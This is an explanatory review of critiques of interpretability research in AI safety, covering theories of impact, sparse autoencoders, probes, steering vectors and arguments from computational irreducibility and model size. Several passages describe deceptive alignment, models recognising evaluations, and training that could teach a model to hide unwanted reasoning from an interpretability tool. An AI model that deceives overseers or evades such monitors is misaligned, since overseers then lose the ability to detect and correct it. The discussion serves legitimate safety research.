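# Critiques of interpretability research as a route to AI safety and as a use of safety talent

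## What interpretability research is and how the dispute over it began

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of AI models by examining their internal workings. Researchers began with image classifiers in the 2010s and turned to language models around 2021. Interpretability then became one of the best-known branches of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. From about 2022, some people within AI safety argued that interpretability had no believable path to preventing a catastrophe and was drawing in too many of the field's new researchers. Defenders answered that looking inside models helps people audit and debug them, and that basic science often proves useful in ways nobody could have planned.

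### Inside a language model

A language model turns text into numbers, transforms those numbers through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by large tables of other numbers, called weights, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input, change with every input. A neuron is, roughly, one position in a layer's list of activations.

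Programmers write the fairly short code that carries out the multiplications, but a training algorithm sets the weights, adjusting billions of them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Reading the code therefore shows how the numbers are combined but almost nothing about why the model refuses one request and grants another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. He says generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah, a founder of the field.

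Black-box methods study a model using only its inputs and outputs, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They usually take fewer resources than methods that examine the model's internals. A long-standing worry about them is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under oversight because doing so serves goals its developers did not intend. Such a model would pass a behavioural test for the wrong reason, and would pass more easily if it had evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Amodei compares this to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, which gives some information but is a poor basis for letting him go.

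### Features, circuits and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer a model, starting from its parts, into algorithms a person can follow. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe its aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Nanda's talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* presents the underlying hypothesis that models learn algorithms humans can comprehend, even though training does not reward making those algorithms legible.

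The basic unit is the feature, a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Bereska and Gavves define it more strictly, as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and concede that the notion is "central yet elusive". A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out a task. In an example Amodei gives from Anthropic's work, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates and triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

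In early vision models, some neurons each represented a single feature, and researchers could see a car detector responding to wheel detectors in an earlier layer. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't find features just by examining neurons one at a time. The leading explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so a model can give each feature its own direction if it tolerates some interference between them.

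Bereska and Gavves set out a toy model of this, which Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. A list of features **x** passes through a smaller layer **h**, and the network then tries to recover the original list:

**h** = W**x**  and  **x′** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, **b** is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between **x** and **x′**, with a heavier penalty for errors on more important features.

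A small example shows why superposition works. Suppose two neurons must carry three features, and the constants in **b** are zero. Give feature A the direction (1, 0), B the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and C the direction (−0.5, −0.87), so that the three are evenly spaced around a circle. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). Reading them back along each direction gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The ReLU sets the two negatives to zero, so the recovery is perfect. When A and B occur together, the activations are about (0.5, 0.87), and the network recovers each at only half strength. Superposition therefore works well when features seldom occur together, as is usual for concepts in text. But it makes the network harder to interpret, because the first neuron takes part in all three features and nobody could tell from that neuron alone which one was present.

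### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Three tools recur throughout the dispute. The simplest is the probe, a classifier trained on activations to detect a concept. In its usual linear form it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

flag the input if w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > t

In a model with three neurons, a probe might have weights (0.8, 0.1, −0.4) and a threshold of 1.0. If the neurons' activations are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.3, which exceeds the threshold, so the probe flags the input. To train the probe, researchers collect examples with and without the concept, such as harmful and harmless requests, record the activations, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. They must therefore know in advance which concept they are looking for. A successful probe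 shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

A steering vector changes the activations where a probe only reads them. It is a direction **v** that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour:

**a′** = **a** + α**v**

With the same activations, a vector of (0.5, 0, −0.5) and a strength α of 4 give (4.0, −1.0, −1.5). The later layers then use the altered numbers, and a negative α shifts the activations in the opposite direction. A common way to get **v** is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. Researchers can also take the direction from a feature they have already found. Anthropic did something close to this with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its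 model with an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

**a** = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ + error

Each **d** is a direction in the dictionary and each f is the strength of that feature on the present input. (Most versions add a constant offset too.) The dictionary has many more directions than the model has neurons, but training rewards solutions in which nearly all the strengths are zero. In its classic form the training minimises

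‖error‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of features. Return to the activations (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and suppose that the SAE uses only two directions from its dictionary, (0.8, −0.6, 0) at strength 2 and (0.6, 0, 0.8) at strength 0.5. Their sum is (1.9, −1.2, 0.4), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.2, 0.1). Anyone who reads only the feature list never sees that remainder.

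An SAE's great advantage over a probe is that it needs no labelled examples, so it might find a concept that nobody thought to look for. A person or another AI model labels each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is active and proposing a meaning. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. This gap matters most for enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous.

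### Mechanistic interpretability and other uses of model internals

Much confusion in the dispute comes from treating these tools as if they were all the same kind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is a review by many researchers, including both Nanda and Stephen Casper, one of the field's sharper critics. It distinguishes reverse engineering, which starts from the network's parts and works out what each one does, from concept-based work, which starts from a concept people already have and looks for it in the activations. Work on circuits and SAEs is reverse engineering, whereas probes and most steering vectors need no account of the model's algorithm.

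Several critics attack only the reverse-engineering project. In the written dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the sceptics doubted that bottom-up work would solve the core problems but were enthusiastic about other methods that use a model's internals. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, criticised a wider range of work, though he was unsure whether steering vectors "really count as interpretability". The sceptics in the dialogue thought he had overgeneralised by extending a justified pessimism about mechanistic work to less ambitious attempts to understand models' internals. The distinction affects how one weighs the evidence, because when a probe beats an SAE at some task, the result counts against a leading mechanistic tool but in favour of looking inside the model.

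Researchers also differ in what they hope to achieve. Those pursuing ambitious interpretability want a near-complete understanding of a model, while those pursuing pragmatic interpretability want measurable progress on a safety task, using whatever tool works. The same SAE can serve either purpose. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed in 2025 that a tool that misses the model's "true" concepts, if such things exist, may still be good enough for debugging a strange failure.

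### Theories of impact and the two claims in dispute

A theory of impact is a step-by-step account of how a piece of research would lower the risk of catastrophe. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects about twenty. In one of the simplest, auditing, a company trains a model, researchers examine its internals for signs of misalignment, and the company deploys it only if the researchers are confident that it is safe. Auditing fails if the tools miss the misalignment or if the company deploys the model regardless of what the researchers find.

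Researchers can test the middle of that chain in an auditing game, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Amodei describes one such game at Anthropic in which several of the searching teams succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. This is evidence about how the tools perform under laboratory conditions, on a deliberately planted flaw.

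Not everyone accepts that research needs such a chain. Nanda's list includes the half-joking question of whether anyone needs a theory of impact for understanding black-box systems. Richard Ngo, replying to Segerie, argued that requiring one is the wrong type of reasoning for novel science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. The sceptics in the 2023 dialogue took a middle position. They did not require a careful plan worked back from the goal, but they worried about work that had neither a clear argument for eventual usefulness nor a task on which performance visibly improved over time.

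Critics claim that interpretability has no credible route to preventing a catastrophe and that it absorbs too much of the talent available for AI safety. People often make these claims together, but either can be true without the other. A method that is unlikely to work may still deserve a few dozen researchers, and the dialogue's sceptics did call mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some resources. Conversely, a useful method may already have more researchers than it can employ well while other work has too few. The claim about talent therefore depends on how many people work in each area, what else they could work on, and why newcomers choose the areas they do.

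Mentors and training programmes strongly influence those choices. Nanda supervised interpretability projects through MATS, a mentorship programme that trains new AI safety researchers, and the sceptics told him in the dialogue that their arguments were directly relevant to what his scholars should work on. Amodei, by contrast, writes in his essay that this is an ideal time to join the field and that interpretability needs many more independent and academic researchers.

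### The dispute in outline

- **Early 2022.** Nanda, then at Anthropic, published his longlist, which gave later critics a target.
- **November 2022.** Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, argued that no shortcut through a model's fine-grained internal data would reliably predict the behaviour of a very advanced system.
- **February 2023.** Casper (2023), in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, opened a series of twelve posts on the gap between interpretability papers and tools that engineers use.
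- **August 2023.** Segerie set out to criticise Nanda's list and ended by rejecting most of the proposed theories of impact.
- **December 2023.** Greenblatt and colleagues published their dialogue, in which Nanda agreed that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for practical purposes but resisted the conclusion that it was very far from becoming so.
- **Spring 2025, the SAE results.** Smith and colleagues reported that SAEs had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.
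- **Spring 2025, the essays.** Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, while Dan Hendrycks, in an essay that Glitchwire's *Rethinking mechanistic interpretability in AI* summarises, argued that the field's central promise had not held up.
- **Summer 2025.** Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper for a leading machine learning conference, found that simple baselines could match several apparent advantages of SAEs.
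- **Late 2025.** The Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability and urged the rest of the field to do likewise.
- **By mid-2026.** The quarrel had spread to the pragmatic programme itself, with *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objecting that a contest against black-box baselines selects for whatever wins the contest, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

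## The proposed routes to safety and the main objections

Neel Nanda published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* on 11 March 2022. He later recalled spending one to three hours on it, and he warned readers that he had not thought hard about the categories. Eighteen of the list's twenty entries fit fairly naturally into six groups. The other two are broader. One is that interpretability speeds up all other alignment research by showing why a model goes wrong, and the other is the question of whether understanding black boxes needs any justification.

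### Six families of routes

Four of the entries concern auditing. For this route to work, tools must catch the fault, and the developer must hold the model back and understand the fault well enough to repair it. Charlie Steiner, whom Segerie quotes in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, pointed out that a team that doesn't know what went wrong will probably get the same result on a second attempt. Other developers, who may lack the tools or not bother with them, must also refrain from releasing something just as dangerous. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this last difficulty, which made him more excited about using interpretability during training, though in the comments on Nanda's list he agreed that nobody has to choose between the two uses.

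Five entries concern better feedback in training. In the most direct of them, a developer builds an interpretability tool into the training objective, so that training minimises something like

L = L_task + β · D(**a**)

where L_task measures errors on the ordinary task, D(**a**) is the tool's score for unwanted reasoning in the activations, and β sets the size of the penalty. Training can lower D by removing the unwanted reasoning. It can also lower D by changing how the activations represent that reasoning, until the tool no longer recognises it. The route works only if training mostly takes the former path.

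Nanda doubted that it would. He preferred to keep the tools for audits, because a model gets no feedback during an audit about how its internals look to the inspector. Other members of a discussion group he ran disagreed. They thought that a very sophisticated deceiver might fool the tool, but that training could produce one only by first producing an unsophisticated deceiver, which the tool would catch.

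Two entries are about predicting future systems. Researchers would identify a mechanism in existing models, work out how it changes as models grow, and use that pattern to forecast what a larger model will do before anyone can test it.

Another family of routes relies on evidence that persuades people. Researchers would have to find an example of a danger that so far exists mainly in theory, such as a model that seems aligned but is not, and show that the example is genuine. Sceptics would then have to change their minds and either work on the problem or agree to slow down. Nanda also passes on a gentler version from Olah, in which people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood don't notice when builders skip the structural analysis, but do notice once they have seen a bridge built properly.

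In the routes through coordination and regulation, rival developers or a regulator would use interpretability tools to check developers' models. Outsiders would need access to the models and tools that work even if the developer tries to defeat them, and someone would need the power to act on a bad result. The last family contains only microscope AI, in which a developer trains a system on a difficult task but never deploys it. Researchers work out how the system does the task, and people then do the task themselves. This requires that the model has learned something people don't know, that they can extract it, and that the developer will give up the income from deployment.

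Nanda's discussion group rated the entries out of ten. Speeding up other alignment research ranked first, followed by the two main auditing entries. Regulation and cooperation between developers ranked last. Nanda called the ratings very off-the-cuff, so they show little more than which routes appealed to interested people in early 2022.

### Whether something simpler would do

Segerie published his reply on 17 August 2023, admitting that he would rather overstate his claims than make ones nobody would discuss. His most general objection is that people could probably achieve any goal of interpretability more easily by other means. He applies this objection to each proposed route to safety. People who audited language models in 2023 questioned them and studied the answers, and interpretability had not helped anyone find the prompts that got round GPT's safeguards. A company that wants to set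 norms for release can already run behavioural evaluations. Segerie cites a paper that proposed fifty practices for AI developers, none of which mentioned interpretability. He also ran two hackathons on misleading correlations in training data, and no participants used interpretability tools even though he strongly encouraged them to. He concedes that this is weak evidence.

The argument is easier to assess on a single route. Take an audit for ordinary harmful behaviour. To conclude that the auditors should leave interpretability out, one needs three premises:

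1. The purpose of the audit is to find faults that would cause harm after release.
2. Black-box testing finds every important fault that interpretability tools would find, at no greater cost.
3. Auditors should not spend effort on a method that adds nothing.

The first premise defines the task, and the last is close to a truism. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about particular tools, models and budgets, and it is stronger than "black-box testing works better". Suppose a model has twenty faults, of which black-box testing finds fifteen and interpretability finds eight. Black-box testing finds more, but if it missed four of the eight, the two methods together find nineteen. The case for using both then depends on how serious those four are and what it cost to find them. A head-to-head comparison doesn't provide that information unless it also reports which faults both methods found.

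*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts 2025) describes a case that supports Segerie's view. Potts works on interpretability and calls it one of his favourite research areas of all time. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour. The company traced the causes through informal analysis and fixed them by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit or mechanistic analysis played no part in anticipating or fixing the problem. Potts says he still has no interpretability success story in safety.

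He says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely for now on large, varied teams attacking it from the outside. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. If he is right, premise 2 could be true today and false later. Segerie reached a similar position when he reviewed his own post around the start of 2025. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that did better than ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic model, but he was no longer confident that this would last.

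The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discussed supporting the field as "industrial policy", meaning a subsidy for work that looks promising but cannot yet compete. This is a coherent answer to Segerie, but it has the usual weakness of industrial policy, that somebody has to decide when the subsidy should end.

### One field with many aims

Segerie also complains that people expect interpretability to serve too many aims at once. He argues that someone who wants better coordination should work on coordination, because a project that helps a little with everything is seldom the best way to achieve any one thing. When Nanda looked back at his list, however, he thought it better to have many possible uses in mind than to plan carefully backwards from one specific and fragile route.

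Nanda's attitude seems sensible for a researcher choosing projects, but a long list of routes can make a field look more likely to succeed than it is, because the routes are not independent. Nearly all of Nanda's routes depend on the tools giving a reliable account of what a large model is doing. To take illustrative figures, if twenty independent routes each had a 5% chance of working, the probability that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all twenty depended on a premise with a 10% chance of being true, that probability could not exceed 10%. Segerie makes a similar point about the route that Nanda's group rated highest, which is that interpretability could speed up other alignment research. He accepts that it could, but only if some of the other routes succeed, and he thinks almost all of them fail.

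By his 2025 review Segerie considered the complaint about multiple aims less important and allowed that interpretability might help somewhat with several at once.

### The case against enumerative safety

Segerie is most critical of enumerative safety, the plan to inspect a model feature by feature. He considers it doomed from the start and thinks many accounts of where reverse engineering will eventually lead amount to the same plan.

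Even a complete list of a model's features might not show whether the model is dangerous. Segerie gives the example of a feature that responds to pictures of guns, which alone does not show whether the system is dangerous or can only recognise a dangerous object. He compares features to atoms, whose individual properties are little help in judging whether something built from them is dangerous. Safety researchers worry about abilities such as hacking, or a model's awareness of its own situation. That awareness probably draws on harmless, useful features, such as those for the date, geographical location and what the user needs, so deleting them would mainly make the model worse. Some of the danger may also lie outside the network. A model that follows instructions from a recipe book uses knowledge that no list of its features contains.

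If the danger lies in combinations of features, there are too many for researchers to examine. A list of 30 million features, about as many as Anthropic has found in a single commercial model, contains about 450 trillion pairs. At a million pairs a second, a computer would need about fourteen years to check them, and groups of three would take more than a hundred million years. Segerie made this objection about neurons, because in 2023 nobody had a usable list of features for a large model. Superposition means that an inspector would have to consider sets of neurons instead of single ones, and even a hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. Sparse autoencoders partly address that version of the objection by supplying a list of directions to look at, but they don't reduce the number of combinations.

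Segerie adds that researchers have not settled what a feature is. This vagueness is a bigger problem for enumerative safety than the blurred concept of "species" has been for biology, because enumerative safety depends on a complete list of features, and nobody can certify that a list is complete without knowing what counts as a feature. He also points out that several groups had already built automatic methods for labelling the neurons of image models. Most neurons could not be described simply, and the labels had not changed how engineers make vision systems more robust.

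*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie's post, accepts much of this, including that understanding an AI completely, down to the neuron, is neither likely nor desirable. It bases its defence of interpretability on what physicists call scale separation. An engineer checking whether a bridge will stand treats it as a structure of rods and loads. She can ignore the vibration of individual crystals in the steel because small-scale events affect the bridge only through large-scale quantities she can measure, such as heat and strain. If neural networks have a similar structure, an auditor could ignore most low-level features and check the handful of high-level behaviours active at each word. The number of possible combinations would then matter little. Similarly, engineers can verify the programs they actually write, even though proving things about arbitrary programs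 is impossible.

The post presents these accounts of networks as "plausible myths", and its author considers none of them more than 50% likely. The author argues that a blanket criticism requires interpretability to fail in the vast majority of possible futures, so one reasonably probable exception refutes it. That logic seems right, and it refutes the claim that interpretability is "doomed". But it doesn't defend enumerative safety in its original form, and the author says it doesn't make interpretability more important than coordination, politics or black-box testing.

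Segerie partly changed his mind on this. The success of sparse autoencoders surprised him, and he wrote in his review that enumerative safety could be an endgame for the field after all. He still had reservations, including that the autoencoders could reconstruct only 65% of the variation in a model's activations, whereas the worked example in the previous section reconstructed about 99%. He also doubted that a fixed dictionary could capture features that spread over several layers or arise only while the model is running. And he still distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and a label such as "deception" doesn't show which of these a feature represents.

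Segerie criticised two other proposals more mildly in the original post. In one, called retargeting the search, researchers find the part of a model that represents its goal and replace the goal, without needing to explain the rest of the model. Segerie called this promising. A commenter who was considering more interpretability work, and had read the post in case it changed his mind, replied that his own plan was closest to this one and that Segerie had barely criticised it. The other proposal is relaxed adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains the model on them. The relaxed version looks for changes to the activations that would have the same effect, so researchers don't have to construct a realistic input. Segerie described this as the only end point for the field that he was "kind of excited about", and by 2025 he leaned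 towards thinking he had been right.

### Explaining what other methods had already found

Nanda's example of prediction was the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue a repeated pattern. When a word appears a second time, the component looks up what followed it the first time and makes the same continuation more likely. Models acquire this ability quite suddenly during training, which Nanda took as a sign that interpretability could reveal how capabilities arise.

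Segerie replies that researchers discovered the jump by measuring the model's errors throughout training and testing whether it could copy a random series of words, rather than through interpretability. They then looked inside the model and found that induction heads appeared at the same time. He says people also observed grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly starts to solve new ones, before they explained it. He asks whether there are any counterexamples, and adds that anyone who wants to know what future systems will do would learn more from reading the latest conference papers.

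A possible counterexample came up in the comments. Researchers trained a small language model on records of moves in the board game Othello and found by probing that it kept an internal representation of the board. When they altered the representation, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. One commenter called this the most striking result in interpretability, because several leading theories of deep learning gave no reason to expect it. Segerie had mentioned the work as useful for outreach, but wondered whether the model's skill at the game was already enough evidence. Skill at Othello does suggest some knowledge of the board, but it can't show what form the knowledge takes or whether the model uses it. However, the result did not provide a forecast about a larger model, which Nanda's route requires.

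Chess research provided a clearer exception, this time concerning microscope AI. Segerie's original post cited a study that tested AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, only for concepts that human players already had. A later study by Schut and colleagues found new concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them to expert players, who improved. Segerie accepted this as an amendment in his review, though he expects general-purpose AI systems to take over the job by simply explaining such ideas to people. He did not change his view on prediction. As far as he knew, nobody had reliably forecast a future system's abilities from its predecessor's internals.

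Explaining an AI system's behaviour after the event can still be useful. In his comment on the original post, Shah suggested using such explanations to investigate serious incidents caused by AI systems. Investigators will want to know whether the system was pursuing a goal of its own, exploiting a badly specified objective or missing a relevant fact, since each diagnosis calls for a different remedy. The tools would have to work on the model in question, but they would not have to predict its behaviour.

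### Whether success could do harm

Most of the objections so far assume that interpretability will achieve too little, but Segerie also worried about the effects of success. Knowledge of how models work can help people build stronger ones, and he thought this use would come first because engineers have clear measures of capability and no comparable measure of safety. He quoted 2023 advice from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that researchers whose findings could significantly advance AI capabilities should "keep their research closed". Soares still supported interpretability research, guessed that it was not yet close to such findings, and favoured sharing results among researchers who promised not to use them to build stronger systems.

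Some gains of this kind have happened. Potts lists several, though he does so to defend the field against the charge of uselessness.

| Finding | Reported gain | Who credits it |
|---|---|---|
| A method for tracing what image classifiers respond to (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) | A leading classifier on ImageNet, the standard test of the time | Potts |
| Induction heads | H3 and BASED, language models with an alternative design called a state space model | Potts; Segerie mentions better architectures in general |
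| Causal abstraction, a way of matching a network's parts to the steps of an algorithm | Better steering of language models from the inside | Potts |
| Register tokens, spare positions that a vision model can use as scratch space | Better vision models | Potts |
| Reading a model's likely answer from its middle layers | Faster output | Segerie, by resemblance only: the paper on faster output does not cite the earlier technique |

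Specific interpretability findings have led to specific AI systems, and these capability gains are well documented. There is much less evidence that they sped up the development of the most advanced models. Peter Barnett, whom Segerie quotes, knew in 2023 of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from one laboratory. He worried more about the future, when trial and error on very large models would become too expensive and developers would look elsewhere for ideas. In his 2025 review, Segerie said that interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities and that it seemed easier to remove abilities with it than to add them. He thought he had probably been wrong to say that the world was too uncoordinated for researchers to publish such work, though he would not be very surprised if the field one day led to a far more efficient way of building AI.

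The same examples support both critics and defenders of interpretability. If work on induction heads led to better architectures, then interpretability has practical value but also carries some risk. Dismissing such gains as minor, as Segerie came to do, weakens the objection that interpretability is harmful but strengthens the objection that it makes little difference.

His other worry, that interpretability could create false assurance, has held up better. Several popular techniques for showing which pixels an image classifier relies on proved misleading when other researchers tested them, and Segerie thinks people easily mistake a satisfying explanation for a guarantee. His review quotes Casper's report that work on sparse autoencoders had led to a widely shared claim that interpretability was about to be solved. According to Casper, at least one policy memo then mocked AI safety advocates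 because interpretability had supposedly been solved already. These are anecdotes, but false assurance requires only that some readers overestimate the results.

Shah objected that the concern about dual use applies to alignment work in general, not specifically to interpretability. Developers can misuse any technique for building aligned models, and training a model against any check may teach it to evade that check. He told Segerie that a more accurate title would have been "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie largely agreed, replying that he did think most alignment work was less important than governance. The concern therefore bears on how much effort should go to technical alignment as a whole, and gives little reason to move a researcher from interpretability to another technical project.

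### Whether science needs a plan

In a comment on Segerie's post, Richard Ngo challenged the method behind all of these objections. He argued that safety researchers spend too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they want and too little following up lines of inquiry that give useful feedback. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before people knew what it was, he wrote, and Galileo would have struggled to give a practical justification for astronomy. Ngo considered interpretability the best available bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and thought this alone was enough to recommend it, although he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

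Segerie answered that this "proves too much", since one could defend almost any research in the same way, and that people have to look at an agenda's details and main difficulties to judge whether it is promising. Ngo replied that fundamental breakthroughs tend to come from deep problems that show fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers get rapid feedback from reality, and that he thought interpretability met this description. If this criterion was not specific enough for Segerie, he said, Segerie's standard would have ruled out almost all great science in the past.

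The criterion answers the charge that the argument would justify anything, but it still relies on examples, such as electricity and astronomy, that come to mind because they succeeded. Potts argues in the same way when he reminds discouraged colleagues that people once regarded number theory and neural networks as irrelevant. We would also need to count the fields that seemed fascinating, gave quick feedback and never produced anything useful to know how reassuring these examples are.

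Another commenter, interstice, accepted Ngo's goal of a principled understanding of deep learning, but suggested working directly on mathematical theories of it and using interpretability to find out where those theories break down. One example is the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network by a simpler model that mathematicians can analyse exactly. Ngo doubted that such theories would ever connect with the real world, but told Segerie that interstice's kind of argument was more productive than Segerie's because it made a positive case for an alternative. In his post, Segerie lists many alternatives, such as benchmarks for dangerous abilities and technical work for regulators, but says he won't argue much for them. Without that argument, it is hard to say how much the world loses when a researcher chooses interpretability.

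A third reply disputed Ngo's remark that safety by design comes from understanding what goes on inside neural networks. The commenter drew an analogy to superconductors. A theory of how they work would be welcome, but it would not tell anyone how to make one cheaply, and engineers can make progress on that problem without the theory. Similarly, the commenter argued, a mechanistic explanation of a network is one kind of understanding, and designing a safe network would still be a separate problem.

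Shah's position was close to Ngo's but easier to test. He described his team's work as a bet on new capabilities for researchers, such as automatically checking what topics a model is considering when it answers a question. He did not try very hard to work out how each project would make the world safer. He liked to apply the tools to practical tasks, such as fixing faults in a model, even where he expected another method to do better for now. His reason was that researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at the task and discover their mistake. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with both Ngo and Shah.

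## Whether a large model can be explained well enough and soon enough

Ngo and Shah defended interpretability without promising that anyone would ever understand a whole model. Ambitious interpretability aims for that, and enumerative safety needs something close to it. Critics doubt that anyone can understand models as large as the ones companies now deploy that fully, and some expect that such an understanding would come too late even if it were possible.

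### Whether there is a shortcut to prediction

Park's objection in *The limited upside of interpretability* rests on an idea called computational irreducibility. Take a system that changes step by step according to a fixed rule F:

**s**(t + 1) = F(**s**(t))

To find a system's state after a million steps of a rule F, one can apply F a million times, which amounts to running the system, or look for a formula that gives the answer with far less work. If F doubles a number at every step, the state after t steps is 2ᵗ times the starting value, which can be calculated without the intermediate values. Astronomers have similar shortcuts for the solar system and can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead. A computationally irreducible system has no such shortcut. Even if its rule is simple and involves no chance, the only way to find its later state is to run it.

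Park takes the concept from ecologists, who use it to explain why they can seldom forecast what an invasive species will do. They can often reconstruct the damage afterwards, but this doesn't help much in forecasting the next invasion. He expects an advanced AI system acting in the world to be similarly hard to predict, because its parts interact in complicated ways, it can create situations that have never existed before, and nobody can list in advance which features of its surroundings will matter. If so, no method, including studying its circuits, can predict its behaviour faster than running it in the environment in question. Park thinks rough, large-scale predictions are still possible, like those that relate a gas's temperature to its pressure. He considers them limited in scope but prefers safety plans that rely on them, such as restricting the actions open to an AI system.

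Park's example is the Human Brain Project, which he describes as a $1.6 billion attempt to build a causally accurate model of the brain. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it, and Park blames its failure on computational irreducibility. He warned that Anthropic could waste its funding in the same way.

Most people who replied accepted that nobody will predict an advanced system's every move, but they denied that safety requires this. One of them, Erik, pointed out that nobody can tell which moves AlphaZero will make without running it, yet someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether the model is still in a training environment, and discover that changing the result makes the model behave very differently. Erik called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but he saw nothing in Park's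 argument that ruled it out. Another commenter, Beth, thought the argument would also rule out useful predictions about human beings, who are complex agents in a complex world, though we make such predictions from people's goals and habits.

Park answered that predictions based on a model's internals would not be guaranteed to hold in an unfamiliar environment. Another commenter noted that he sometimes asked for predictions that were *likely* to hold and sometimes for predictions that were *guaranteed* to. No science outside fundamental physics meets the stricter standard. Chemists' approximate models work well under new conditions, while ecologists' often don't, and the commenter doubted that anyone could say in advance which field interpretability would resemble. I think the dispute depends mainly on this question, and a general theorem about complex systems won't settle it.

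The comparison with neuroscience is weaker than Park suggests. Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience, pointed out that AI researchers know a network's complete wiring, learning rule and training data. They can also read every activation exactly, make identical copies, and change any part to see what happens. An experiment that takes a few minutes on a network might take months on mice, and would produce noisy readings from a tiny fraction of the neurons. Beren also suspected that the Human Brain Project might simply have been badly managed.

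One commenter defended Park by arguing that these replies considered only the kinds of misalignment people can already imagine. An AI system that keeps learning and modifying itself could do harm through long chains of effects in the outside world, which inspecting its internals would not capture. That seems true, but it counts equally against testing a model in a laboratory. Park recommended running the system in its exact environment, which isn't possible before release if that environment is the world. Doing so may also be dangerous, and he proposed containment like that used in laboratories for the most dangerous viruses. In his reply to Beren, Park said he mainly doubted that interpretability would progress fast enough to solve alignment in a short time. This claim is more modest than the one irreducibility would support, and more plausible.

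### Whether a person could grasp the explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also begin from complex systems, but they argue mainly from the size of models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. Researchers want a description that a person can work with, ideally one that fits in short-term memory, which Hendrycks and Hiscott estimate holds less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. Such a description would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If that much compression were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

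Researchers can still produce a shorter description by keeping the main features and dropping the rest. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that this discards the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity handles those cases, and the risks often arise there. An auditor who knows how a model treats ordinary requests may know nothing about the one unusual request that leads it to do something terrible.

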